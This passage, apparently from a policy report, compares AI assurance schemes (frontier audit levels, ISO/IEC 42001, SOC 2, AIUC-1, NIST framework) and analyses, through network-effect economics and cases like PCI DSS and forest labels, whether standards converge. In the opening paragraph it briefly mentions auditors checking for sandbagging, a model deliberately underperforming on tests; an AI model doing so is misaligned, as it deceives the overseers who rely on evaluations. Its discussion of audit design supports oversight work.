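At AAL-1, an auditor might spend three weeks sending prompts to a system and report no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion covers only that system and the testing methods the auditor had time to use. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether the company reported the results fairly, and confirm that the audited model was the one customers were using. The auditor would also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. The auditor could read records of past decisions and interview staff to find out whether the company had followed its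 own rules for releasing a model.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for cases where outsiders cannot assume that the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety, much as inspectors verify arms-control treaties. In January 2026 they judged that companies could already undergo AAL-1 audits and that AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

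The costs and dates are loose estimates, and several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or would sell audits. The grading is still useful. If each audit report under the White House accord stated its level, readers could tell a three-week test from an investigation lasting most of a year.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen:

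- **The auditor sees the wrong system.** A developer has many models besides its main public one, including research models and special versions for particular customers. The public model may be the safest of them.
- **The system changes.** Even if the model stays the same, the developer can relax a filter or give it access to a new tool. A finding about the old arrangement may no longer hold.
- **Safe parts form an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of an agent that carries out long tasks. The reverse is also possible, since strong outside controls can keep a risky model in check.
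- **The security is in the wrong place.** A developer might protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on poorly defended computers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public safeguards. Thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

To avoid these mistakes, an auditor would examine a company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power might have trained a model it did not disclose.

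Because it covers so much, a company-wide audit is expensive, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it is hard to achieve in practice. It also has no single standard comparable to ISO/IEC 42001. Where the law and best practice are vague, the auditor has to rely on the company's own policies, and a company with undemanding policies can follow them perfectly. The audit produces a report on the auditor's findings, which is closer to an attestation than to a certificate. For Pellworth, such a report would be useful background, but it would not show whether the model writes accurate discharge letters.

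### The NIST framework: guidance without a certificate

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), often appears alongside these schemes, but it is voluntary guidance that a company cannot pass or fail. It divides AI risk management into four functions: setting up policies and responsibilities ("govern"), working out what each system is for and whom it could harm ("map"), testing and tracking the risks ("measure"), and deciding what to do about them ("manage").

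Under each function, the framework lists outcomes for a company to aim at, such as understanding and documenting the laws that apply to its AI. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and Zeltser notes that it offers no direct path to certification. If Pellworth told the hospital that it followed the framework, the hospital would have only Pellworth's word for it. Pellworth could hire a consultant to check, but the consultant would have to decide what counted as following the framework, and another consultant might decide differently.

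The framework can still influence certification indirectly, because a company that has already used it to assess its risks will have much of the material an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor asks for.

### How far the schemes compete

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Main evidence | How often | Result | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Procedures, records and interviews | Usually yearly, with recertification every three years | Certificate | Whether a particular product is safe |
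| SOC 2 (Type II) | A service company's security and related controls | Samples of records from 6–12 months | Usually yearly | Auditor's opinion, with any exceptions | Whether the AI gives wrong answers or obeys an attacker |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and the controls around it | Code, settings, logs, documents and adversarial tests | Tests every three months, audit every year | Certificate | Whether other agents or later versions are safe |
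| Frontier audit | A frontier developer as a whole | Ranges from queries and documents to full access | Ranges from once to continuously | Report at a stated level of assurance | At the lower levels, whether the company hid something |
| NIST framework | Nothing, unless the company arranges a check | None required | No set interval | None | Whether the company follows the guidance |

Most of these schemes could succeed without displacing the others. Pellworth could organise its work around the NIST framework and give customers a SOC 2 report on its security. It could also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the company and an AIUC-1 certificate for the letter-drafting system, while its model supplier underwent a frontier audit. Schellman, which audits against both AI standards, recommends them as a pair. It suggests that companies with mature AI governance start with ISO/IEC 42001 and that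 those with stronger technical safeguards start with AIUC-1. Schellman earns more if clients buy both, but the table supports its view that the two standards serve different purposes.

Some of the requirements overlap. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 both require a company to identify its risks, assign responsibility, check its suppliers and prepare for failures, and SOC 2 auditors look for some of the same access controls. An assessor that accepted evidence from an earlier audit could save a client a good deal of work. EN 18286, a European standard for AI quality management that supports the EU's AI Act, is a closer rival to ISO/IEC 42001 because both concern how a company runs its processes.

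The schemes also compete, since a small company may be able to afford only one and many customers will not know how they differ. If the hospital group's contract asked only for "AI certification", an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could take the place of an AIUC-1 certificate, even though the ISO/IEC 42001 auditors may never have tested any letters.

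## What pushes standards towards a single winner

If Pellworth can afford only one certificate, it will probably choose the one that most hospitals recognise. The next supplier will reason the same way, and its choice will make that certificate better known. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) analyses competition between such products. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railways, for which a track gauge is more useful if more connecting lines use it.

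The popularity of Pellworth's certificate matters only because of other people's habits, since the certificate doesn't have to be compatible with anyone else's. Buyers are the most obvious example. A purchasing officer who has read twenty ISO/IEC 42001 certificates knows where to find the scope and what it usually leaves out, but might need a day to understand an unfamiliar certificate.

Assessors have to train staff before they can offer a new kind of audit. If this costs £200,000, an assessor with 10 clients must recover £20,000 from each, but one with 200 clients needs only £1,000 from each. Popular standards therefore tend to be cheaper to certify against.

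Insurers need a record of claims before they can safely offer certified companies a discount. Suppose 2% of certified companies make a claim each year, compared with 3% of uncertified ones. With 100 certified companies, an insurer would expect two claims instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000, it would expect 200 instead of 300 and could offer the discount, which would give more companies a reason to get the certificate.

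Finally, a buyer can require a particular certificate in its contracts. This is the strongest of the four pressures, because Pellworth then has to get that certificate even if it prefers another.

### Arthur's model of tipping

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) studied how a small lead can decide a whole market. In his model, companies arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each also benefits from every earlier company that made the same choice.

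For a company that prefers B, let *a* and *b* be the value of each technology on its own merits, *r* the benefit per earlier adopter, and *n*(A) and *n*(B) the numbers of earlier adopters. The company picks A if

*a* + *r* × *n*(A) > *b* + *r* × *n*(B)

or, rearranged, if

*n*(A) − *n*(B) > (*b* − *a*) ÷ *r*

The left side is A's lead. The right side is the company's preference gap divided by the benefit per adopter.

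Suppose standard A involves a review of documents and standard B involves tests of the product. A company called Pellworth considers B worth £10,000 more, but each company that uses a standard adds £500 to that standard's value. If A has 20 more users than B, those users make up the £10,000 and Pellworth is indifferent. If A's lead is any larger, Pellworth picks A, and other companies with the same preference do too. Companies that prefer A would pick it anyway, so every newcomer now adds to A's lead, and the market has tipped towards A.

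Luck largely decides which standard wins. If the two kinds of company are equally common and have equally strong preferences, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. On average, 441 (21²) companies arrive before either standard gets 21 ahead. Each standard starts with an even chance of winning, but an early lead of 10, perhaps thanks to a trade association's recommendation, would raise A's chance to 74%.

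The result gets harder to reverse over time as A's lead grows. A subsidy of just over £500 would persuade Pellworth to choose B when A leads by 21, but it would take more than £50,500 when A leads by 121. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may fail to dislodge an entrenched technology. Companies that expect A to win may also choose it well before its lead reaches the threshold.

The model probably overstates how easily certification converges on one standard. In the model, every adopter adds the same benefit, but once all hospitals recognise a certificate, another thousand adopters add little. If the benefit in the example stopped growing at a lead of 15, it would never exceed £7,500, and companies with a £10,000 preference for B would keep choosing B. Certificates also expire, so a company can switch standards more cheaply than a railway can relay its track.

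The model also does not suit frontier developers, because there are so few of them. Suppose five of the six companies that signed the White House accord had adopted A, and the sixth preferred B. The sixth would choose A only if each of the five adoptions made A more valuable to it by more than a fifth of the amount by which it preferred B. Companies in such a small group are more likely to agree on a standard by talking to each other.

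### How a market can stay with the worse standard

The standard that gets ahead first may not be the better one. A document review is easy to launch because many assessors already know how to do one, while a testing standard may improve more with use as testers learn how systems fail. Suppose the document review is worth £10,000 to its first user and gains £500 with each further one, while the testing standard starts at £5,000 and gains £1,000. The first company picks the document review, and so does every company after it. After 40 companies, the document review is worth £30,000 to the next one, but the tests would be worth £45,000 if all 40 had chosen them instead.

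Companies may stay on a worse standard even if they all want to leave it. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that companies with identical preferences move to the better standard together if they know they agree, because each can count on the others to follow. If they are unsure what the others want, they can fail to move, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

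For example, suppose Pellworth and a competitor each hold a document-based certificate worth £10,000. A testing-based certificate would be worth £15,000 to each if both had it, but only £4,000 to a company that had it alone. If Pellworth switches first and its competitor follows with probability *p*, Pellworth expects 15*p* + 4(1 − *p*), in thousands of pounds. This is more than 10 only if *p* is above about 55%. If each company thinks the other has a 50% chance of following, both keep the document-based certificate, although both would gain if they both switched. Each also has a reason to wait, because it can still follow if the other goes first.

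Talking helps if both companies want to switch standards, which is one reason to have standards committees. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make inertia worse when one company would lose by switching. Farrell and Klemperer discuss other coordination failures in their survey of research on network effects, including markets that split between standards and users who wait to see what everyone else does.

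The owner of a better standard can sometimes break the deadlock by offering to compensate any company that switches alone. If it promised such a company slightly more than £6,000, neither company would risk a loss by switching, and the owner would pay nothing if both did. A private owner such as AIUC has a commercial reason to make this offer, while a committee that writes a public standard usually has less to gain from it and less money to spend.

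In a second article, published in 1986, Farrell and Saloner showed that newcomers can also move to a new standard too quickly, stranding the users of the old one. Just announcing a future standard can change the outcome, because it gives newcomers a reason to wait.

### How the card companies merged their standards

A market can end up with one standard without tipping. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe four routes: users choose separately, interested parties negotiate in a standards organisation, everyone follows a leader, or users bridge the differences with converters or by using several products. The security standard for payment cards came from a mixture of negotiation and leadership.

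In the early 2000s, the card companies had separate security programmes for businesses that handled card numbers. Visa had its Cardholder Information Security Program, Mastercard had Site Data Protection, and American Express, Discover and JCB had their own. A shop that accepted all five cards had to follow five overlapping sets of rules. In December 2004 the companies combined their requirements into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 they founded a council to maintain it.

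Shops had little choice about adopting PCI DSS. The card companies have contracts with the banks that process card payments, and those banks write the standard into their own contracts with shops. A shop that ignores it risks penalties and eventually losing the ability to take cards. In terms of Arthur's model, the size of a shop's preference gap hardly mattered, because no other standard would have let it stay in business on the same terms.

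The merger was possible because five gatekeepers could agree on one standard and then impose it on everyone else. They also gave up little by merging, since they made their money from payments and didn't need separate security rules to compete. Each kept its own enforcement programme, so they shared requirements but still controlled their own deadlines and penalties.

AI does not yet have a group comparable to the card companies, which mainly set requirements for other businesses. The signatories of the White House accord are few enough to agree on a standard, but they would be setting requirements for themselves and would have an obvious interest in keeping them easy. The closest equivalents would be large buyers, insurers, governments and cloud companies that sell other developers' models. A cloud company could require a certificate from every developer on its platform, but some developers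 might leave unless its competitors did the same.

### Who holds the AI certificates

ISO (2025) publishes survey figures on the number of valid certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, its information security standard. Similar figures do not seem to exist for ISO/IEC 42001. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Drives Shift to Formal AI Governance* (2026), a review by a security company, found no official worldwide count as of July 2026.

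Bright Defense lists several prominent holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, based on their own announcements. KPMG Australia announced in October 2024 that it was the first organisation to gain the certificate through BSI. Amazon's cloud business gained one a month later for four services, including Bedrock, through which it offers AI models. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft gained one that year for its Azure AI Foundry models and Security Copilot. OpenAI later stated that its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers its consumer and business products and its models. At least two of the six signatories of the White House accord therefore use the standard.

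The certificates companies have announced are decent evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 has become respectable among large companies, but weak evidence that the market is converging on it, because companies rarely announce that they decided against certification. Without a total count of certificates, nobody can work out the standard's market share or whether its growth is accelerating.

AIUC-1 is newer and has fewer known users. KPMG's American firm holds a certificate for an agent, and KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. It also says that more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies belong to the consortium that helps shape the standard. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for audit firms, announced its certificate in May.

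Counting company names makes adoption of AIUC-1 look wider than it is. According to CFO Dive, KPMG's certificate covers a single agent, which interviews staff by voice to record their expertise. KPMG doesn't think every agent needs certifying. Bright Defense cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that the average Global Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Unless certification becomes far cheaper or one certificate can cover many agents, even an enthusiastic company will leave most of its agents uncertified.

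KPMG and Fieldguide also hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In Arthur's model, a company that adopts one standard is lost to the other. Here each company adopted both, so both standards could grow quickly without either displacing the other. A single winner is more likely to emerge among standards of the same kind than across different kinds.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

In October 2026 AIUC gained access to many more potential users by partnering with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the body behind SOC 2. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai, whose firm audits against both SOC 2 and AIUC-1, describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly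 tests. The offering is still in pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

A company with a SOC 2 report already has an auditor, evidence on file and customers who ask for the report. If adding AIUC-1 to that work saved Pellworth £6,000 compared with buying it separately, a £10,000 preference for a rival standard would shrink to £4,000. In the earlier example, the lead AIUC-1 needed to win Pellworth over would fall from 20 companies to 8. Customers who know SOC 2 would also get used to seeing AIUC-1 beside it. The partners announced the offering months before its full launch, so some companies may put off choosing a rival, as Farrell and Saloner's second article would predict.

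AIUC has used the same approach with buyers. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, added AIUC-1 to its STAR registry, so that companies looking for a supplier there can see which have certified agents.

These partnerships give AIUC-1 a large audience, but SOC 2 users adopt it only if they buy a second certificate, and they may decide they don't need one. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA is consulting on changes to SOC 2. According to a notice for a KPMG webcast, the new criteria are expected to cover emerging technologies such as AI. If the revised SOC 2 report covers most of what a hospital wants to know about AI, the hospital may ask for nothing more, and the AICPA's changes would then have weakened demand for its partner's standard.

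In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends independent reviews of high-risk AI at financial institutions but adds that the requirements need not prescribe a particular certification framework. AIUC has not asked financial regulators to make its own standard compulsory.

### How strong the forces are for AI

Buyer recognition is probably the strongest force at present. Orloff's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* cites a survey in which customers had directly asked four out of five organisations how they manage AI risk. Orloff expects ISO/IEC 42001 to become a basic condition of doing business within two years, as SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 did before it. On this view, companies will seek the certificate mainly to avoid losing business to competitors that have it, which would be a network effect.

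Orloff advises A-LIGN, a firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 services, and the same article contains evidence that the pressure is still mild. Buyers who ask about AI risk currently accept the answer that certification is "on our roadmap", so they have not yet forced anyone to choose a standard. Bright Defense also considers it unclear how soon ISO/IEC 42001 will go from a preferred signal to a default requirement.

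The supply of assessors helps established standards against newcomers but does little to favour one established standard over another. Schellman and BSI work with both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, so they earn money whichever a client prefers. The largest accountancy firms could have more influence. Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC are developing AI assurance services. If all three built these around the same standard, many of their clients would probably adopt it, but each firm also has a reason to promote its own method.

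Insurance has so far been a weak force for convergence. Soupel (2026), in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance*, reports that commercial insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when they set premiums and terms, but this falls well short of offering a discount for a particular certificate. Insurers have had little time to collect claims data from certified companies, and each new generation of models makes older claims less informative. AIUC is an exception because it insures the agents it certifies. If larger insurers also adopted its standard, insurance could quickly become a strong force for convergence.

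Contracts could push suppliers towards one standard fastest, but few buyers seem to insist on a specific AI certificate yet. Orloff notes that purchasing departments are only starting to add such filters. The hospital group in the example asks for certified suppliers without naming a standard, so Pellworth can still choose. If that group and a few others of its size named ISO/IEC 42001 in their standard contracts, suppliers of medical AI could converge on it within one round of purchasing, long before they had made the hundreds of separate choices in Arthur's model.

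## What keeps rival standards alive, and how they recognise each other

Even if every hospital named ISO/IEC 42001 in its contracts, banks might ask for something else. Hospitals worry about wrong doses, while banks worry about AI agents that pay fraudulent invoices, so tests designed for one are of little use to the other. If buyers care enough about this difference, it can outweigh the advantage of using the most popular certificate, and the market stays divided.

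Governments also like their own rules. A regulator that adopts a foreign standard has to accept later changes to it, and still answers to its own legislature if the standard fails. The standard also may not fit local law, which is partly why Europe is writing its own AI standards instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001.

The owner of a standard may also lose money by giving it up. AIUC depends on income from certificates and the insurance that goes with them, whereas the card companies made their money from payments, so AIUC would need a very good reason to merge AIUC-1 into a public standard. Non-profit owners can have similar motives, since fees often pay their staff and a merger would make some of them redundant.

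### When a second certificate is cheap

Rival standards also last longer if companies can reuse evidence from one certification in another. Suppose a certificate costs £100,000 and a company can reuse 70% of the evidence when it applies for a second one. If the cost falls in proportion, the second certificate costs £30,000.

A cheaper second certificate can stop a market from tipping to one standard. Suppose Pellworth has ten customers, each worth £20,000 in profit over the life of a certificate. Eight insist on standard A and two on standard B, so a B certificate would bring in £40,000. If it cost the full £100,000, Pellworth would get only the A certificate. Other suppliers would do the same, and the two customers would have nobody to buy from until they accepted A. If the B certificate cost £30,000 instead, Pellworth would get both, and the two customers would have no reason to accept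 A.

In general, a company that already holds A will add B if

*s* × *V* > *C* × (1 − *r*)

where *s* is the share of its customers that insist on B, *V* is the profit from all its customers, *C* is the cost of a certificate on its own and *r* is the share of that cost it saves by reusing evidence. In the example, B needs more than half of Pellworth's customers if nothing can be reused, but only 15% if the saving is 70%.

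The real saving is probably smaller. Assessors charge for planning, review and paperwork however tidy the client's records are. If these fixed charges make up £20,000 of the cost, Pellworth saves 70% of only the other £80,000. The second certificate then costs £44,000, which is more than the two customers are worth. The saving also depends on whether the second assessor accepts the first one's evidence.

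### The two forest labels

Forestry has had two large rival labels for more than 25 years. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) introduced forest certification in 1993, with support from environmental groups, to reduce tropical deforestation and the loss of biodiversity. The organisation now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) started in Europe in 1999 to suit small forest owners there, and began endorsing standards from other continents in 2004. The FSC sets international standards, while PEFC endorses national ones, including America's Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the timber industry's association founded.

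PEFC certifies a larger area of forest than the FSC, but the FSC is growing. PEFC's *Publications* page gives a certified area of about 296 million hectares in September 2025. Wood & Panel's *FSC declares their annual report of 2025* (2026) gives 171.4 million for the FSC, up 7.4% in a year.

The two labels are strong in different places. The International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO, 2024) reports that PEFC had 65% of certified forest worldwide, but that the FSC had nearly 57% in ITTO's producing member countries. In Germany, PEFC covered 79.3% of the forest in 2024 and the FSC 10.9%, according to *Indicator*, a page by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). Large owners can shift such figures on their own. The government of the German state of Hesse, for example, withdrew its state forest from the FSC.

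Many forest owners hold both FSC and PEFC certification. The doubly certified area grew from about 39 million hectares in 2012 to 69 million in 2016, according to Midland Paper's *Double certification on the rise, joint PEFC/FSC data shows*, and PEFC (2021) put it at 95 million in mid-2020. The two organisations have published joint estimates since 2016, because adding their totals counted these forests twice.

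This looks like the effect of the £30,000 certificate, but double certification only partly explains why both labels survive. The 69 million hectares with both labels were 16% of all certified forest. Estimates by Textile Exchange, a non-profit that tracks the materials in clothing, imply a similar share in 2024, when 9.7% of the world's forests had at least one label and about 1.5% had both. Most certified forest therefore has only one label, and differences between owners and countries probably do more than double certification to keep both organisations in business.

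The two labels have come to cover many of the same subjects, but they have not become equally strict. In the United States, the FSC prohibited owners from converting forest to other uses except in limited areas, while SFI had no specific policy on this. Both addressed old forests, but only the FSC required owners to identify and restore them. When both programmes revised their rules in 2010, the gap between them widened on many more issues than it narrowed. The FSC added requirements on matters such as clear-cutting and protected areas, while SFI added some on worker training and public education, which arguably help the industry anyway. In 2015, SFI moved closer to the FSC on chemicals, plantations and harvesting on tribal land.

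A shopper who sees either label on a packet of paper may reasonably assume that the two mean much the same. AI buyers could make the same mistake if they compared only the contents pages of two standards. Both might have a section on human oversight, but one might require a doctor to read every letter while the other requires only a written policy.

AI standards may still converge further than forest labels have. Each forest stays in one country and its label has to suit only one owner's practices, but Pellworth can sell the same software in fifty countries and would save money if they all had the same requirements.

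### The attempt to merge accounting rules

Unlike the forest labels, the world's two main sets of accounting rules were supposed to become one. American companies follow US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes. Most other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). A company can report different profits under each system, which makes it harder for investors to compare companies.

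Paul Pacter, a former IASB member, describes the attempt to align international and US accounting rules in Journal of Accountancy's *What have IASB and FASB convergence efforts achieved?* (2013). In 2002 the European Union decided to require IFRS for companies listed on its regulated exchanges from 2005, and many other countries followed. That same year, the IASB and FASB signed the Norwalk Agreement, pledging to make their rules "fully compatible" as soon as practicable. People generally took this to mean that accounts that complied with US GAAP would also comply with IFRS, even if the wording differed. If one board had a clearly better rule, the other would adopt it, and if neither rule was good enough, they would write a new one together.

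The United States then made the differences less costly for foreign companies. Foreign companies that used IFRS and sold shares in America had to show what their profit and equity would have been under US GAAP. In 2007 the SEC, America's securities regulator, dropped this reconciliation requirement. Before the change, one SEC commissioner called it progress towards mutual recognition with the European Union and said investors seemed to make little use of the reconciliations. Compliance Week reported that some people in the profession feared the decision would hinder convergence. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chair, replied that regulators and the market would keep up the pressure.

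The boards agreed on a common standard for revenue, which matters to almost every company. But by October 2014 they had diverged on leases and financial instruments, the finance magazine CFO (2014) reported. They also dropped joint projects on insurance contracts, the presentation of accounts, and liabilities and equity, according to IAS Plus' *IASB-FASB convergence*. Hans Hoogervorst, who chaired the IASB, told CFO that convergence had been "a limited-scope project", although the plan had promised full compatibility.

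The SEC could have ended the rivalry by adopting IFRS for American companies. In 2012 its staff finished a long study of this option without making a recommendation. According to IAS Plus' *SEC staff report on IFRS* (2012), the staff thought well of IFRS overall but worried about gaps in areas such as insurance and mining, and about countries applying the same rules differently. They also disliked the IASB's reliance on funding from large accounting firms, and suggested that the United States might need a way to protect its own market, such as having the FASB endorse each international rule. In a speech that year, a staff member said that the vast majority of participants in US capital markets did not support adopting the IASB's standards directly (SEC, 2012).

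IFRS dominates by number of jurisdictions but not by economic output. In 2018, 144 of 166 jurisdictions required it for all or most companies, but the IFRS Foundation (2018), the IASB's parent body, put their combined output at $35 trillion out of a world total of $76 trillion. Companies in the United States, the largest market, still use US GAAP, and the Foundation lists no plans to change this.

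Pacter concluded that convergence could be a useful transition but that only outright adoption would produce a single set of rules. The 2007 decision may have made adoption less likely, since foreign companies no longer had to pay for a second set of figures and so had less reason to press for a merger. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the boards disagreed about the substance of several rules and American companies had little to gain from switching. But an AI regulator that accepts foreign certificates should expect a similar effect. Developers would already have most of the savings a merger would bring, so the remaining differences could last for decades.

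Recognition is also easier to reverse than a merger. Companies had relied on the SEC's 2007 decision for 18 years when the agency's chair, Paul Atkins, warned in September 2025 that the SEC might need to reconsider it if the IASB did not get full, stable funding (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

### Who is working on AI security

AI has many more organisations to reconcile. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, mapped 18 initiatives on AI security and governance. It counted at least six that launched between April and August 2026, and the others include older bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers.

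The 18 initiatives do different kinds of work, so they are not all rival standards. Zenity classifies six as developing shared standards and practices, three as defending infrastructure, four as coordinating governments, three as building open-source tools, and two as sharing information or attacking systems to find their weaknesses. An organisation that shares news of attacks, for example, has no standard that could compete with ISO/IEC 42001. Only two or three of the 18 work on certification and compliance.

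The overlap is greatest in AI agent security, which seven initiatives address. Six belong to what Zenity calls a broadly Western ecosystem: the Coalition for Secure AI, OWASP (a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses), the benchmark maker MLCommons, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST's Agent Standards Initiative and the Open Secure AI Alliance. Each is working on how agents prove their identity and what they are allowed to do, but they have no shared working group. If Pellworth built its agent to suit one group's method, it might have to rebuild part of the agent for a customer that had chosen another.

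The same few companies take part in many of these initiatives. Zenity found Google and Microsoft in ten each and Anthropic in eight. This overlap could help the groups converge, because a company that wants to avoid duplicate work can press for the same standard in several groups at once. It could also keep all the groups going, because joining ten costs little for a company of Google's size and gives it a voice in whichever one succeeds. But these companies don't control the whole field. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched, includes more than 100 other companies but excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

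Zenity, a security company, chose which initiatives to include and could benefit from making the field look confusing. Its membership counts may change, as several of the newest groups have not published a list of members. Even so, the duplicated work on agents is a concern. Zenity recommends a small industry body that would track who is doing what and point out overlaps early, without writing standards of its own. This body would be cheap but would have no power over a group that preferred its own method.

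### Accepting another scheme's work

Organisations can make rival schemes easier to use together without merging them. The simplest tool is a mapping table, often called a crosswalk, which lists the requirements of one standard next to the closest match in another. In a table comparing AIUC-1 with ISO/IEC 42001, the row on suppliers would show a good match, so Pellworth could use the same records for both. The row on quarterly attacks by outside testers would have little or nothing on the ISO/IEC side, so Pellworth would know it needed new evidence.

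Such tables already exist for AI. NIST, for example, has published one that maps its risk management framework to ISO/IEC 42001. They help with planning, but they don't oblige any assessor or customer to accept the match. Two requirements in the same row can also differ in strictness, as the forest labels show.

Agreements between accreditation bodies have more force because they affect whether a certificate is accepted abroad. Suppose UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited the firm that certified Pellworth, and a customer in Japan has never heard of UKAS or the firm. Accreditation bodies treat each other's accreditations as equivalent under their worldwide arrangement, so the customer can rely on the British certificate without asking for a second audit.

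Mutual recognition between national accreditation bodies works only if both sides already use the same standard. It could let one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate be accepted in many countries, but that certificate would not count as an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC accredits its own auditors, so AIUC-1 certificates don't gain wider acceptance through national accreditation bodies in this way.

Governments have their own agreement for certifying the security of computer products, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A manufacturer that has had a firewall certified in one member country doesn't need to repeat the process in the others. Some members accept certificates but issue none. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* page.

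The arrangement covers only some certificates. Common Criteria grades its assessments by evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the assessor examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's information security agency BSI (not the British Standards Institution), describes the arrangement's current version, ratified in September 2014. Members recognise assessments up to EAL2, along with checks on how the manufacturer fixes flaws. They also recognise certificates based strictly on a collaborative protection profile, which is a jointly written set of requirements for one type of product.

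The previous version of the worldwide arrangement, from 2000, covered certificates up to EAL4. Governments have since narrowed what they accept from assessors abroad and put more weight on requirements they wrote together. A product can still have a higher grade at home. GlobalPlatform, an industry association, reports that France's national security agency certified the association's requirements for the protected area of a device's processor at EAL2+. Members of the worldwide arrangement recognise this certificate as EAL2, while a smaller European group recognises the full EAL2+.

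Governments probably accept shallow assessments more readily because they can repeat the tests if they doubt the results. A deep assessment depends more on the assessor's judgement and on confidential material that a foreign government may never see. Frontier audits could have the same problem. A government might accept a foreign audit at AAL-1, the lightest grade, but insist on its own inspectors for AAL-3, where the auditor has to catch a company that is lying.

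AI does not seem to have an equivalent of the Common Criteria arrangement yet. Such an arrangement would need governments that already run certification schemes for AI products, and a level of testing they all trust.

### China and the government AI institutes

China's work on AI security standards is the seventh effort on agents that Zenity counted, and the hardest to connect with the others. A national committee, TC260, runs it, and Chinese companies and research institutes write the drafts. Zenity found no meaningful channel, formal or informal, between this work and the other government-led efforts, although they address the same technical problem on a similar timetable. China does take part in the international committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. China and the other governments could therefore end up sharing that standard while testing agents in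 quite different ways.

Government AI institutes have moved closer to common tests. In a 2024 statement in Seoul, Britain, the United States, Japan and other signatories agreed to cooperate through a network of institutes. Members have since tested the same models together to compare their methods, because small differences in wording, language or scoring can change a result. But even with a shared method, each government can still decide what score is good enough, so they do not yet have a common standard.

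Adding countries to the network would make agreement harder in some respects. India, which was not in the original group, set up an institute in January 2025. Zenity reports that the institute's priorities include tests in local languages and AI for places with limited resources. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may answer them in Tamil, so a common test that satisfied India would have to be broader than one designed for Britain and the United States.

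China and the other governments might be able to share tests without trusting each other's assessors. If they agreed on a set of questions and a way to score the answers, each could run the test on its own computers and compare the results, at least for models that both could obtain. They would still have to take each other's word on the parts of an audit that depend on a developer's private records.

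## How European Union law gives standards legal force

A government can give its standard legal force at home even if it cannot persuade others to share it. The European Union has done this for decades with products such as toys and lifts, and has begun to do so with AI. Its 2024 AI Act puts heavy duties on the makers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems stand alone and have sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as choosing between job applicants. Others are part of products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

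The Act sets only general requirements for these systems. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Lawmakers left such details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### From the request to the Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to gain legal force. It originated in May 2023, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for a set of standards on high-risk AI. The Commission updated the request in June 2025, after the Act had become law.

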